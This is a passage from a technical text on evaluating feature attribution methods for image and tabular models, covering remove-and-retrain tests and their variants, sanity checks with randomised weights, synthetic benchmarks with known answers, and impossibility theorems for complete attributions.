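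### How ROAR works

ROAR has four steps:

1. Train a network on the original images.
2. Score every pixel of every training and test image with the attribution method under test.
3. In each image, replace the highest-scoring pixels, for example the top 90%, with a fixed average colour.
4. Train a new network from random starting parameters on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

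Lower accuracy means a better score for the attribution method. Unlike LOCO, which removes the same component from every example, ROAR removes different pixels from each image.

Hooker and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on three collections of photographs: ImageNet, Food 101 and Birdsnap, which covers bird species. They tested 18 ways of ranking pixels, most of them variants of gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, and removed between 10% and 90% of the pixels. They trained five networks for each combination and averaged the results. As controls, they ranked pixels at random and with a Sobel filter, which finds edges without using a trained model.

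Photographs are highly redundant. A network retrained and tested on ImageNet images missing a random 90% of their pixels was right 63.53% of the time, compared with 76.68% when trained and tested on clean images. A network trained only on clean images was right 0.5% of the time on the altered ones, so most of its drop in accuracy came from the unfamiliar look of the images rather than from lost information.

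| How the researchers chose the 90% of pixels to remove | ImageNet accuracy | Food 101 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 76.7% | 84.5% |
| At random | 63.5% | 68.4% |
| Sobel filter | 65.9% | 69.6% |
| Gradients | 66.8% | 78.4% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2% | 80.9% |
| Guided Backprop | 70.4% | 75.7% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (of gradients) | 11.1% | 8.3% |
| VarGrad (of gradients) | 10.4% | 15.7% |

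Gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop did no better than random removal, except that Guided Backprop was slightly ahead on Food 101 and Birdsnap when the researchers removed only 10% of the pixels. Ordinary SmoothGrad did even worse on Food 101, where a network trained without SmoothGrad's top 90% of pixels was still right 83.1% of the time. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random removal on all three datasets.

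To find the reason, Hooker and colleagues squared the scores of the basic methods before ranking them, which puts large negative scores next to large positive ones. This alone made the basic methods slightly better than random, but it accounted for only a small part of the advantage of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. The researchers also noticed that these two methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered over the image. They left the explanation to future work.

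### What retraining changes

To show why retraining was necessary, Hooker and colleagues generated artificial data with 16 inputs:

$$x_i = 0.1\,a_i z + d_i\,\eta + 0.1\,\epsilon_i$$

The outcome is 1 if the signal $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Only four of the 16 inputs contain the signal, because $a_i$ is zero for the other 12. All 16 contain the shared noise $\eta$, and each also has a little noise $\epsilon_i$ of its own. The researchers fitted a least squares model and deleted inputs in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 that contained no signal. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made this ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until all 12 were gone.

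But the fixed model did use those 12 inputs. They contain the shared noise without the signal, so a least squares model generally gives them weights that help cancel the noise in the other four. A retrained model can cancel the noise using the four alone. A ranking that puts the 12 first is therefore wrong about where the signal is in the data, but less wrong about what the fixed model relies on.

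Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that ROAR evaluates a different model from the one that produced the scores. They argued that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. If accuracy doesn't drop, either the pixels were uninformative or other pixels contain the same information. If other pixels do contain it, accuracy should fall sharply once ROAR removes the last copy, which is why ROAR tests several levels of pixel removal.

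This remedy does not work for a model that ignores redundant inputs. Suppose a small decision tree uses only one of two identical inputs. A correct attribution method ranks that input first and gives its copy a score of zero, the same as the useless inputs. A random ranking may delete both copies sooner, and so get a better ROAR score than the correct one. For such models, Hooker and colleagues recommended recalculating the scores after each round of retraining, though they considered this unnecessary for deep networks.

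Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) developed this idea for text in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP by Recursively Masking Allegedly Important Tokens and Retraining*. Their recursive ROAR masks a small share of the words, retrains the model, scores the remaining words with the new model, and repeats. If a text contains the same information twice and the first copy is masked, the new model has to use the second, and a good attribution method should then find it. They compared four attribution methods on eight datasets with two kinds of language model, and found that the best method depended on both the model and the task. Because each new ranking comes from a new model, recursive ROAR tests an attribution method in general, not its map of the original model.

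### The shape of the hole

A retrained network can also learn from which pixels are missing. ROAR fills the gaps with a single colour, so they are easy to see. If a good map covers a bird exactly, the gap has the outline of a bird, and the network may recognise the species from that. Accuracy then stays high because the map was accurate. (Learned masks can leak the answer in the same way, as in the example of cats, dogs and black corners.)

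Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) proposed a variant, ROAD (remove and debias), to reduce this leak. As Park and colleagues describe it, ROAD fills in the missing pixels by noisy linear interpolation. Each missing pixel gets a value estimated from its neighbours plus a little random noise, so the network can no longer easily tell which pixels are original. The method depends on neighbouring pixels having similar values, so it works for images but not for tables.

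### Why blurring a map improves its score

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2026) found that blurring an attribution map usually improves its ROAR score, although blurring cannot add any information about the model. This is another problem with ROAR, and ROAD does not solve it.

Let $A$ be the map for an image $X$, $\tilde A$ the blurred map, and $Z$ the model together with the attribution method. The program that blurs the map sees only the map, so

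$$I(Z; \tilde A \mid X) \le I(Z; A \mid X)$$

This follows from the data processing inequality, the rule that processing never increases Shannon information. The ROAR score instead depends on $I(X'_t; Y)$, the information about the label $Y$ that remains in the altered image $X'_t$ after removing a fraction $t$ of the pixels. Blurring can lower $I(X'_t; Y)$, and so improve the score, even as it destroys information about the model.

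Song and colleagues proved that a map can score better on ROAR even when it no longer depends on the model. In their example, there are two coins and the label is the first coin. Suppose there are two equally likely models, and the map ranks the first coin higher for one and the second coin higher for the other. ROAR deletes the higher-ranked coin, so half the time the first coin survives and the label is still visible. If a constant map always ranks the first coin higher, ROAR always deletes the label, which gives a perfect score. The constant map succeeds only because it happens to favour the right coin, so the example doesn't show that such cases are common.

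Their experiments suggest that it is common for images. They used CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CUB-200 (200 species of birds), and removed 10%, 30% or 50% of the pixels. With nine kinds of map, this gave 81 comparisons. Blurring the map with a Gaussian filter lowered the retrained accuracy in 76 of them, and a filter that spreads each local maximum over its neighbours lowered it in 74. Under ROAD, the counts were 78 and 76. Many of the differences were small. Grad-CAM maps, which are already coarse, showed no clear effect.

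The researchers also measured each map's total variation, which is low for blurry maps. In every combination of dataset and removal level, total variation accounted for at least 82% of the differences in accuracy between attribution methods. Zhang and colleagues had seen a sign of the same effect in 2021. Their InputIBA maps scored slightly worse on CIFAR-10 than Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations, but smoothing the InputIBA maps closed the gap.

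Processing can increase usable information, so the inequality alone does not show that blurring is a trick. A blurred map might rank regions better than a speckled one because it averages out noise that hid what the network was using. But this defence cannot explain a comparison that Song and colleagues made on CUB-200 without using attribution. They removed half the pixels from each image and retrained the network. It was right 71.0% of the time when the removed pixels were scattered at random, and 28.2% of the time when they formed a single random rectangle of the same area. With 90% of the pixels removed, the figures were 62.0% and 5.3%.

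A network can reconstruct a scattered missing pixel from its neighbours, but not the middle of a large hole. Hooker and colleagues compared SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad with baselines that removed scattered pixels or edges, but not with one that removed random blocks. Some of the two methods' apparent advantage may therefore come from removing connected regions, regardless of which ones.

### GOAR

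Park and colleagues objected that ROAR either deletes a pixel entirely or leaves it untouched. Suppose two images from different classes differ by 1 at the first pixel, by 2 at the second and hardly at all at the third. One map assigns the pixels (1, 2, 0), which matches the difference, and another assigns them (2, 1, 0). A network can tell the images apart as long as either of the first two pixels remains. Accuracy falls only after ROAR deletes both, so both maps get the same ROAR score.

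Their alternative, geometric remove-and-retrain (GOAR), subtracts a multiple of the map from the image, so every pixel changes in proportion to its score. This can leave faint traces of the map that a new network would learn to recognise, so GOAR adds a little noise and uses a diffusion model to make the image realistic again. It retrains with increasingly large multiples and counts every test image that a network has misclassified at any multiple so far. The count is cumulative because a large enough shift can move the images of two classes past each other, which makes them distinguishable again.

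Park and colleagues tested GOAR on artificial data with 64 inputs, where the gradients of a trained network pointed along the true difference between two classes. When they mixed increasing amounts of random noise into the gradients, ROAR and ROAD scores stayed the same, while GOAR scores were better for the cleaner gradients. They also compared all three tests against models simple enough to show directly which inputs matter, using three tabular datasets and six measures of agreement. GOAR tracked these known answers best in 17 of the 18 cases. On census data, for example, GOAR scores had a correlation of 0.97 with how well a map's top inputs matched the model's, compared with −0.75 for ROAR.

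On real tabular data, gradients and SmoothGrad performed best under GOAR. The design of the test may partly explain this. A gradient is a direction in which the output changes fastest, so moving an image against it is a natural way to use it. Integrated Gradients scores are contributions, which need not point in such a direction. Park and colleagues accepted that deleting pixels is a reasonable test when the aim is to rank individual pixels.

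### The sign issue

In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) offered a different explanation of why established attribution methods score worse than random under ROAR. A negative score usually means that a pixel is evidence against the class in question. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest scores first, so it removes those with large negative scores last. Cai and colleagues called this the *sign issue* and argued that these pixels often reveal the label.

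For example, a handwritten 7 and a handwritten 1 share a long stroke. The stroke can get a negative score in a picture of a 7, because it also suggests a 1, and a positive score in a picture of a 1, where it is the main evidence. ROAR therefore deletes the stroke from the 1s and leaves it in the 7s. Since the stroke occurs only in 7s in the altered dataset, a new network can learn to use it to recognise them.

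Suppose the ten digits are equally common and only 1s and 7s have the stroke. In the original dataset, the presence of the stroke provides 0.27 bits of information about whether a digit is a 7. After the removal it provides 0.47 bits, which is enough to determine whether the digit is a 7. Cai and colleagues proved a general version of this result. They assumed that ROAR deletes the shared feature from every image of the class that the feature supports and from no image of the class that it counts against. Real maps will only approximate this assumption.

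A pixel can get a negative score even if it supports the correct class. Image networks convert their raw class scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. A pixel that raises the correct class's raw score can lower its probability if it raises other classes' scores more. Take three classes with raw scores of 0, so that each has a probability of 33%. If a pixel adds 1 to the score for "7", 2 to the score for "1" and nothing to the third, the probability of "7" falls to

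$$\frac{e^1}{e^1 + e^2 + e^0} \approx 24\%$$

A correct attribution of the probability must then give the pixel a negative score, so negative scores on the object itself are not always a fault in the map. This second cause disappears if the user explains the raw score instead of the probability, but pixels shared between classes can still get negative scores.

Cai and colleagues noted that useful information can also survive the removal because the original network failed to learn from some informative pixels or ignored them as redundant. In both cases, the map can describe the network correctly and still do badly under ROAR.

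### Keeping the top pixels instead

One remedy for the sign issue is to rank pixels by the absolute value of their scores. Cai and colleagues preferred to reverse the test with *keep-and-retrain*, which deletes the lowest-scoring pixels first and trains a new network on the rest, so higher accuracy means a better map. ROAR requires a map to find all the information about the label, while keep-and-retrain only requires the top pixels to be useful.

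They ran both tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and STL-10 (small photographs in ten classes), keeping 10% of the pixels each time. In the table, the first figure is accuracy with the highest-scoring 10% kept (keep-and-retrain), and the second is accuracy with the lowest-scoring 10% kept (ROAR).

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 78.6% / 78.6% | 63.3% / 63.3% | 60.2% / 60.2% |
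| Gradients | 94.4% / 88.9% | 72.6% / 74.1% | 60.4% / 62.2% |
| SmoothGrad | 97.3% / 89.3% | 83.5% / 84.2% | 62.7% / 65.9% |
| Integrated Gradients | 99.0% / 97.0% | 83.9% / 79.5% | 72.0% / 60.7% |

Under ROAR, all three methods looked worse than random on every dataset. Under keep-and-retrain, all three looked better than random, and Integrated Gradients came first each time. The MNIST results for Integrated Gradients fit the sign issue well. A retrained model could identify the digit almost perfectly from either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring pixels, so most of the uninformative pixels must have been in the middle of the ranking.

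Cai and colleagues suggested interpreting the two tests together. If the scores have the right signs, the pixels with the highest scores should be more useful than those with the lowest. Integrated Gradients passes this check on all three datasets. Gradients and SmoothGrad pass only on MNIST, though they fail narrowly on CIFAR-10.

### Why did keep-and-retrain look uninformative before?

Hooker and colleagues had already tried keep-and-retrain in their appendix and found that it barely distinguished between attribution methods. With 10% of the pixels left in Birdsnap images, keeping the highest-scoring ones gave accuracies from 47.8% to 65.4% across 12 methods. Accuracies under ROAR varied much more, from 5.2% to 65.0%.

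Cai and colleagues attributed the difference to a mixture of signed and unsigned scores. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad never give negative scores, so their lowest-scoring pixels are unimportant ones. The lowest-scoring pixels of the signed methods are those with large negative scores, which can reveal the label. Comparing the two kinds of method under ROAR therefore exaggerates how well ROAR distinguishes good maps from bad ones. Hooker and colleagues' own results on Birdsnap, where accuracy on whole images was 66.7%, show the pattern:

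| Method | Scores | Highest-scoring 10% left | Lowest-scoring 10% left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | 37.2% | 38.1% |
| Gradients | Signed | 57.5% | 56.1% |
| Integrated Gradients | Signed | 62.6% | 60.3% |
| SmoothGrad | Signed | 64.6% | 65.0% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | Unsigned | 55.3% | 12.4% |
| VarGrad | Unsigned | 55.0% | 9.2% |

For the signed methods, it made little difference whether the researchers kept the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked pixels in the image. The two tests also ranked the methods in opposite orders. SmoothGrad did worst under ROAR and best under keep-and-retrain, while the two unsigned methods fell from first to last among the attribution methods in the table. The sign issue explains much of this, but the blur effect probably contributes. If SmoothGrad-Squared removes a whole bird, the remaining image is mostly background.

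The leak through the shape of the mask also affects keep-and-retrain, since a new network could learn from the positions of the remaining pixels. Those positions could account for some of the 99.0% accuracy on MNIST.

### Fine-tuning instead of retraining

Cai and colleagues also proposed *keep-and-fine-tune*, which adapts the original network to the altered images instead of training a new one. Their strictest version updates only the final layer, which turns the network's internal features into class scores. Updating only this layer makes the test depend more on what the original network had learned, and it takes much less computation. Both versions ranked the three methods in the same order as keep-and-retrain on all three small datasets.

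They then applied the strictest version to two networks on ImageNet. With 10% of the pixels left, ResNet-50 was right 24.7% of the time on pixels selected with Integrated Gradients, compared with 13.0% on random pixels. On Swin, a vision transformer, Integrated Gradients reached 9.9%, barely above the 8.0% for random pixels. Adding SmoothGrad's noise to Integrated Gradients raised accuracy to 35.6% on ResNet-50 and 42.9% on Swin.

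The researchers suggested two reasons for the failure on Swin. Most of the straight line from the baseline to the image may lie where the network's output is flat, so the average slope carries little information. Effects may also cancel out along the line. For the function $(x_1 - x_2)^2$ with a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives both components a score of zero at (1, 1), because the slopes are zero along the whole line. Yet resetting either component alone would change the output by 1. Noise moves the calculation off the line, where the slopes are no longer zero.

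Cai and colleagues supported their tests partly by noting that the rankings matched theory, which they think favours Integrated Gradients over SmoothGrad and SmoothGrad over gradients. This reasoning is somewhat circular, because such a test is meant to find out whether the theoretically favoured methods work. The tests may also favour Integrated Gradients because they fill the missing pixels with the same baseline that the method uses to calculate its scores. Cai and colleagues considered it necessary to use the same baseline, and argued that replacing pixels in another way, as ROAD does, could itself bias the results.

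### Two further tests that keep some of the pixels

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) introduced a test called DiffROAR. It trains one network on the pixels with the largest gradients and another on the same number of pixels with the smallest gradients, then subtracts the second network's accuracy from the first's. A positive difference means that large gradients mark the more useful pixels. Ordinary image networks often failed this test, while networks trained to withstand small adversarial changes to their inputs passed it. DiffROAR ignores the signs of the gradients, so the sign issue cannot explain the failures.

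In *Overinterpretation Reveals Image Classification Model Pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021) searched each CIFAR-10 photograph for 5% of its pixels from which a trained network could still make a confident prediction. People could not recognise the objects from these pixels, but new networks trained on only the selected 5% were about as accurate as networks trained on whole photographs. The researchers concluded that the pixels contained genuine statistical patterns in the dataset. The positions of the pixels may also have helped, because a network that had seen the whole photograph chose which pixels to keep. In either case, a map can do very well at keep-and-retrain without showing anything that a person would recognise as the object.

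### What a ROAR score measures

A ROAR score measures how much information about the labels a newly trained network of the same design can still use after the pixels chosen by an attribution map are removed. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2019) therefore describes ROAR as a test of which features are important over a whole dataset for a model to learn. A large fall in accuracy shows that the removed pixels together held information that was not available elsewhere in the image. If accuracy stays high, enough information remained, whether in redundant pixels, pixels with negative scores or the shape of the removed region.

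The score is much weaker evidence about the original network. In the earlier example of two thermometers that always agree, a correct map ranks the one the bicycle model uses above its copy, but deleting that thermometer's readings does not make a retrained model worse. Deleting a random rectangle, however, can lower accuracy a lot, even though the rectangle does not depend on any network. A fall in accuracy should count in favour of a map only if it is larger than the fall from deleting random regions of similar size and smoothness. For this reason, Song and colleagues recommended reporting each map's total variation alongside its score.

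If the original network is tested with its parameters fixed, the masked images are again unlike those it was trained on. Fine-tuning the last layer is a compromise between this and full retraining. Training the network on masked images before it is put to use avoids the need to choose, because the network can then be tested unchanged on images of a familiar kind.

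## How do the methods fare when the right answer is known?

Nobody knows exactly which pixels an ordinary image classifier uses, so a wrong attribution map is hard to recognise. Researchers can get around this by designing experiments in which they know the right answer in advance. They can destroy what a network has learned, change its inputs in a way that cannot affect its predictions, or alter a dataset so that only one feature predicts the label. They can also generate data from a formula and calculate each input's importance exactly.

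### Random weights and random labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether attribution maps depend on the model at all. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random values one layer at a time, from the output back to the input. After each step they recalculated the map and compared it with the original. If the map stays the same while the network loses everything it learned, the method cannot help find faults in the network.

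Guided Backprop failed the test in which the model's layers are randomized. Its maps hardly changed even when every layer was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backprop's maps by Grad-CAM's, failed in the same way. Gradients and Grad-CAM passed.

The result for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input depended on how the researchers measured similarity. After they randomised several blocks of layers, the maps for one photograph still showed the outline of a bird. The rank correlation with the original map also stayed high if they ignored the signs of the scores, but with the signs included it fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

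Both methods multiply by the input, which is enough to produce this pattern. Suppose a handwritten digit fills 20 of 100 pixels, and the other 80 are black with a value of 0. With a black baseline, any network gives those 80 pixels a score of zero. Even if a trained and a random network give unrelated scores to the 20 digit pixels, the rank correlation between the absolute values of their scores across all 100 pixels is about 0.98, because the same 80 pixels rank lowest in both. If the scores keep their signs, and positive and negative scores are equally common, the expected correlation is zero.

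The high correlation is therefore not an error in the scores, but it can mislead someone who judges a map by eye, because the digit appears even when the network has learned nothing.

In a second check, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it predicted more than 95% of the shuffled labels correctly. The network had to memorise them, and it did no better than chance on new images. They then compared this network's maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially. Guided Backprop still marked most of a digit as positive evidence. The digit also remained visible in the maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, although many attributions changed sign.

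This check is harder to interpret because an accurate method could produce similar maps for a network that has memorised random labels and a properly trained one. The first network still responds to something in the image, and it might respond to the same strokes of a digit as the second. Passing either check is also weak evidence of accuracy, because a method that turned the network's parameters into meaningless speckle would pass both.

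*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends both checks to networks that locate and name objects. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the layer-by-layer check to HiT, a vision transformer designed to be interpretable patch by patch. Randomizing HiT's weights changed its maps a great deal. The paper takes this as a sign that the model uses the highlighted regions, but the check shows only that the maps depend on the weights.

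### Shifting every input by a constant

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, changed the numbers that represent an image without changing what the network does with it. Their first network received handwritten digits with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). For the second, they subtracted 1 from every pixel, so the scale ran from −1 to 0, and adjusted the first layer to compensate. If a unit in that layer has weights $w$ and a constant $b$, and every image shifts by $m$, replacing the constant with $b - w \cdot m$ cancels the shift:

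$$w \cdot (x + m) + (b - w \cdot m) = w \cdot x + b$$

The two networks therefore make the same prediction for every digit and have the same gradients. Both were right 98.3% of the time. Kindermans and colleagues argued that their attribution maps should match too, a requirement they called *input invariance*.

Gradients and Guided Backprop gave identical maps for both networks, but gradient times input did not. A white pixel with a slope of 2 scores $1 \times 2 = 2$ on the first scale and $0 \times 2 = 0$ on the second, while a black pixel with the same slope goes from 0 to −2. Integrated Gradients failed with an all-zero baseline, because zero is black on the first scale and white on the second, but passed when the baseline was the darkest value in the dataset. SmoothGrad had the same result as the method it smoothed.

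A shift can also vary from pixel to pixel. When Kindermans and colleagues added the same checkerboard to every image, Integrated Gradients failed with every baseline they tried, and the checkerboard appeared in the maps. They also constructed a shift from a hand-drawn cat to manipulate the map for a digit.

Integrated Gradients would have passed if its baseline had received the same checkerboard as the images, because the formula depends only on the differences between the input and the baseline and on the slopes between them. It failed because the baseline stayed the same when the scale changed. This matters in practice because engineers routinely rescale their data, which can change what an all-zero baseline means. Guided Backprop passed even though its maps barely depend on what the network has learned, so passing the test can prove very little about a method.

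### Objects pasted into scenes

The next step is to control which features a network uses. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. They made 100,000 pictures in which every kind of object appeared in every kind of scene. One network learned to name the objects and another to name the scenes. Testing both on altered pictures confirmed that they used different parts of the image:

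| Test pictures | Accuracy at naming objects | Accuracy at naming scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Objects in scenes | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Objects on a grey background | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scenes without the objects | 9.7% | 95.5% |

A good attribution method should score the object's pixels higher for the first network than for the second. Among the methods that score parts of an image, Grad-CAM showed the largest difference, followed by SmoothGrad. Guided Backprop's maps hardly changed between the networks.

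Yang and Kim also trained ten scene classifiers. They put a dog in every bamboo forest image and varied how many of the other nine scene classes had dogs. When only bamboo forests had dogs, removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When all ten classes had dogs, accuracy fell only from 95% to 93%. Grad-CAM's scores for the dog followed this decline in the dog's effect much more closely than the other image methods' scores did.

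Another test compared an object's score with that of the scenery it covered. The scene classifier did slightly better without the objects, so the object should usually score lower. Gradients and Grad-CAM ranked the two correctly most often, but the best method depended on the comparison, since gradients had done poorly in the one between networks.

For their final measure, Yang and Kim adjusted the pixels of a dog until adding it to a picture left the network's class scores almost unchanged. Most methods other than gradients and Grad-CAM still gave the region a much higher attribution than before in over 80% of pictures. But Yang and Kim had discarded negative attributions. If one half of the dog raises a class score by 5 and the other half lowers it by 5, the dog has no overall effect. Attributions of 5 and −5 are then correct, but they look like a mistake once the −5 is dropped.

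### Making one feature the only clue

Planting a feature in a dataset does not guarantee that a network uses it. In an earlier benchmark, dogs and birds always had different backgrounds, and a correct map was supposed to highlight only the background. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) found in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that a network trained on those images could be highly accurate using the animals alone, the backgrounds alone or both.

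They solved this by taking photographs of two bird species and flipping each label with a probability of 50%, so the species no longer predicted the label. They then chose one of the two labels and altered every image that now had it, for example by adding a watermark, blurring a region or shifting its colours. A network that is right 95% of the time on new images must be using the alteration, because guessing would be right only about 50% of the time.

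Of 100 networks, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. For these, Zhou and colleagues measured the share of the total attribution (ignoring signs) that fell in the region where the alteration could occur. This share should have been close to 100%, but none of the five methods (gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) came consistently close. SHAP did best, with an average of 69%. Random scores would have averaged 40%, because the region covered 40% of the image on average.

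The maps often highlighted a watermark's location more clearly when the watermark was present than when it was absent. A network can identify the unmarked class by the missing watermark, so a correct map would highlight the ordinary-looking patch where the watermark would have been. If the map misses that patch, an analyst may be misled about why the network chose that class. SHAP was also better at finding conspicuous watermarks than faint ones, although analysts most need help with the faint ones.

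Zhou and colleagues then let the birds predict part of the answer by keeping each label with probability $r$. The birds alone allow an accuracy of up to $r$, while the alteration allows 100%. In Shapley terms, the alteration adds 0.5 to accuracy if it arrives first and at least $1 - r$ if it arrives second. Its share of the total improvement is therefore at least

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\big[0.5 + (1 - r)\big]}{0.5} = 1.5 - r$$

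At $r = 0.7$ this is 80%. SHAP scores followed the expected trend for watermarks but not for the other alterations. Gradients stayed in the expected range only for images that contained a watermark.

Part of the shortfall may not be an error in the methods. High accuracy shows which pixels allow the network to predict the label, but the network's output can still vary with other pixels. If a branch in the background raises the network's confidence from 96% to 99%, a sensitivity map should highlight the branch. Such a map is still a poor tool for finding a hidden watermark.

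The researchers ran a similar test on *attention weights*, which some people read as importance scores for words. They gave beer reviews random labels, then replaced every article ("a", "an" or "the") with "the" in reviews labeled positive and with "a" in reviews labeled negative. The network was right over 97% of the time, so it must have used the articles. The articles made up 7.9% of the words but received only 8.6% of the attention. In a harder version, only the articles in the second half of each review predicted the label. Over 11 training runs, these received 12.0% of the attention on average, about the same as the useless articles in the first half.

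Zhou and colleagues recommended a "dry run" before analysing a real model, in which researchers train a model that must use a known feature and check that the attribution method finds it. *AttributionLab* (2023) extends this idea to a fully synthetic environment, acknowledging that such settings look primitive beside real networks but proposing them as a laboratory test before deployment. For tabular data, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen cite a similar test, a 2026 benchmark by Raj Katakam that compares attribution scores for individual predictions with reference values calculated from the formula used to generate the data.

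No method did well on all of these tests. Grad-CAM passed the random-weights check and did well on pasted objects, but it did not reliably find the planted alterations. Most of the image networks were convolutional, and the attention experiment used a small recurrent network, so the results may not apply to large transformers.

### What complete attributions cannot reveal

Some failures follow from the axioms themselves. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that satisfy both completeness, measured here relative to the model's average output over the baseline, and *linearity*. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each component, each component's score must be the same as if its function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

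Consider a model that uses only temperature, and let $g$ be its prediction at each temperature. The two properties together fix the score:

$$\phi = g(x) - \mathbb{E}[g(X')]$$

Here $x$ is the morning's temperature and $X'$ is drawn from the baseline. The score depends on the predictions at $x$ and at the baseline, but not on the predictions just above or below $x$. The table gives three possible bicycle models for a 30 °C morning, with a baseline of 5 °C.

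| Model | Rentals at 5 °C | Rentals at 30 °C | Rentals at 32 °C | Score for temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 400 | 420 | 200 |
| B | 200 | 400 | 380 | 200 |
| C | 600 | 400 | 420 | −200 |

Models A and B have the same score but respond to extra warmth in opposite ways. Models A and C respond to it identically but have opposite scores.

Now suppose an analyst has to decide from the score alone whether extra warmth raises or lowers the prediction. Let $t$ be the probability that the analyst answers "lowers" on seeing a score of 200. The answer is right with probability $1 - t$ for model A and $t$ for model B, and these always add up to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues proved the same for any pair of local behaviours. If *specificity* is the lowest probability of a correct answer among models with the first behaviour, and *sensitivity* is the lowest among models with the second, then

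$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

A coin flip, which is right half the time for both, already reaches this limit.

The theorem needs two assumptions. The baseline must include values outside the range that the analyst is asking about, which is nearly always true of a black image or a sample of training data. The class of models must also be flexible enough to combine any local behaviour with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Common neural networks meet this second condition, but linear models don't, so if model A were linear, the analyst could infer a slope of 8 rentals per degree from the score of 200 over 25 degrees.

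The theorem concerns worst-case specificity and sensitivity, so attributions may still work well on the models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues also studied average performance. One of their simple families is $f(x) = ax^2 - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. At $x = 1$ the slope is $2a - 1$. If the baseline is equally likely to be −0.8 or 0.8, the score is $0.36a - 1$. The slope is positive when $a$ is above 0.5, but the score is positive only when $a$ is above about 2.78, so their signs disagree for 31% of models. Bilodeau and colleagues report between 25% and 50% for models of this kind. The disagreement rate depends heavily on the baseline. With a fixed baseline of 0.8, the signs disagree for only about 2% of models.

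The researchers then tested neural networks on eight standard datasets of tables and images. They varied one input component at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. They used attribution scores to predict whether raising the component would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing on both. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did better on simple tables, but on images every method was close to random guessing.

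A Shapley value of zero does not guarantee that an input has no effect. It may only mean that the model's output equals its baseline average, even if a small change in the input would change the output. Bilodeau and colleagues cited a study of clinical trials which concluded, from Shapley values near zero, that certain entry criteria had no effect on a measure of patient survival.

For very small changes, the theorem does not apply to the gradient. The gradient is 10 for models A and C and −10 for model B, so it gives the right direction each time. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommended running the model on the altered inputs. For example, to find out what a bicycle model predicts at 32 °C, one can run it with the temperature set to 32 °C. Retraining would not help, because the question is about one fixed model.

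The scores in the table are also still correct despite the theorem. They measure how many more rentals the model predicts at 30 °C than at 5 °C, not what happens at 32 °C.

### Recovering importance from simulated data

Measures based on predictive value need a different kind of test, because the correct answer is a property of the data. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen gave an example in which the outcome is $y = zw$ plus noise, where $z$ and $w$ are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. A third input, $q$, is correlated with $z$ but does not affect the outcome. The table gives the exact scores under squared error for a correlation of 0.9, with the permutation importance of an ideal model added for comparison.

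| Input | Marginal importance | LOCO | Shapley value of predictive performance | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z$ | 0 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 2 |
| $w$ | 0 | 1 | 0.635 | 2 |
| $q$ | 0 | 0 | 0.135 | 0 |

All four columns are correct, each under its own definition of importance. As in the earlier examples, marginal importance misses inputs that help only in combination, and the Shapley value gives $q$ credit because it can stand in for $z$. A simulation that marked one column wrong for not matching another would be testing the definition rather than the method.

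Yasenov and Adams-Cohen therefore compared each estimate with its own target. They generated data for 48 scenarios, with 200 or 1,000 observations, 10 or 50 inputs, and three levels of correlation. The outcome was a linear function of the inputs, a function with thresholds, a smoother nonlinear function, or a sum of products like $zw$. In each scenario, 60% of the inputs were useless, and some of the others were near-copies of useful inputs or stand-ins like $q$. They repeated every scenario 50 times.

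They were mainly interested in *tabular foundation models*, neural networks trained in advance to make predictions from tables. Such a model takes a new table's labelled rows as context and predicts without changing its parameters. To calculate LOCO, they removed a column from the context instead of retraining the model. They compared two of these models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, with three methods that combine many decision trees (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost) and with elastic net, a form of linear regression.

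The first column of results below is the prediction error beyond the unavoidable noise, as a share of the outcome's variance. The other columns show the share of the truly important inputs that each model identified. If $k$ inputs had a positive score under the target, the researchers calculated what share of them were among the $k$ highest estimates.

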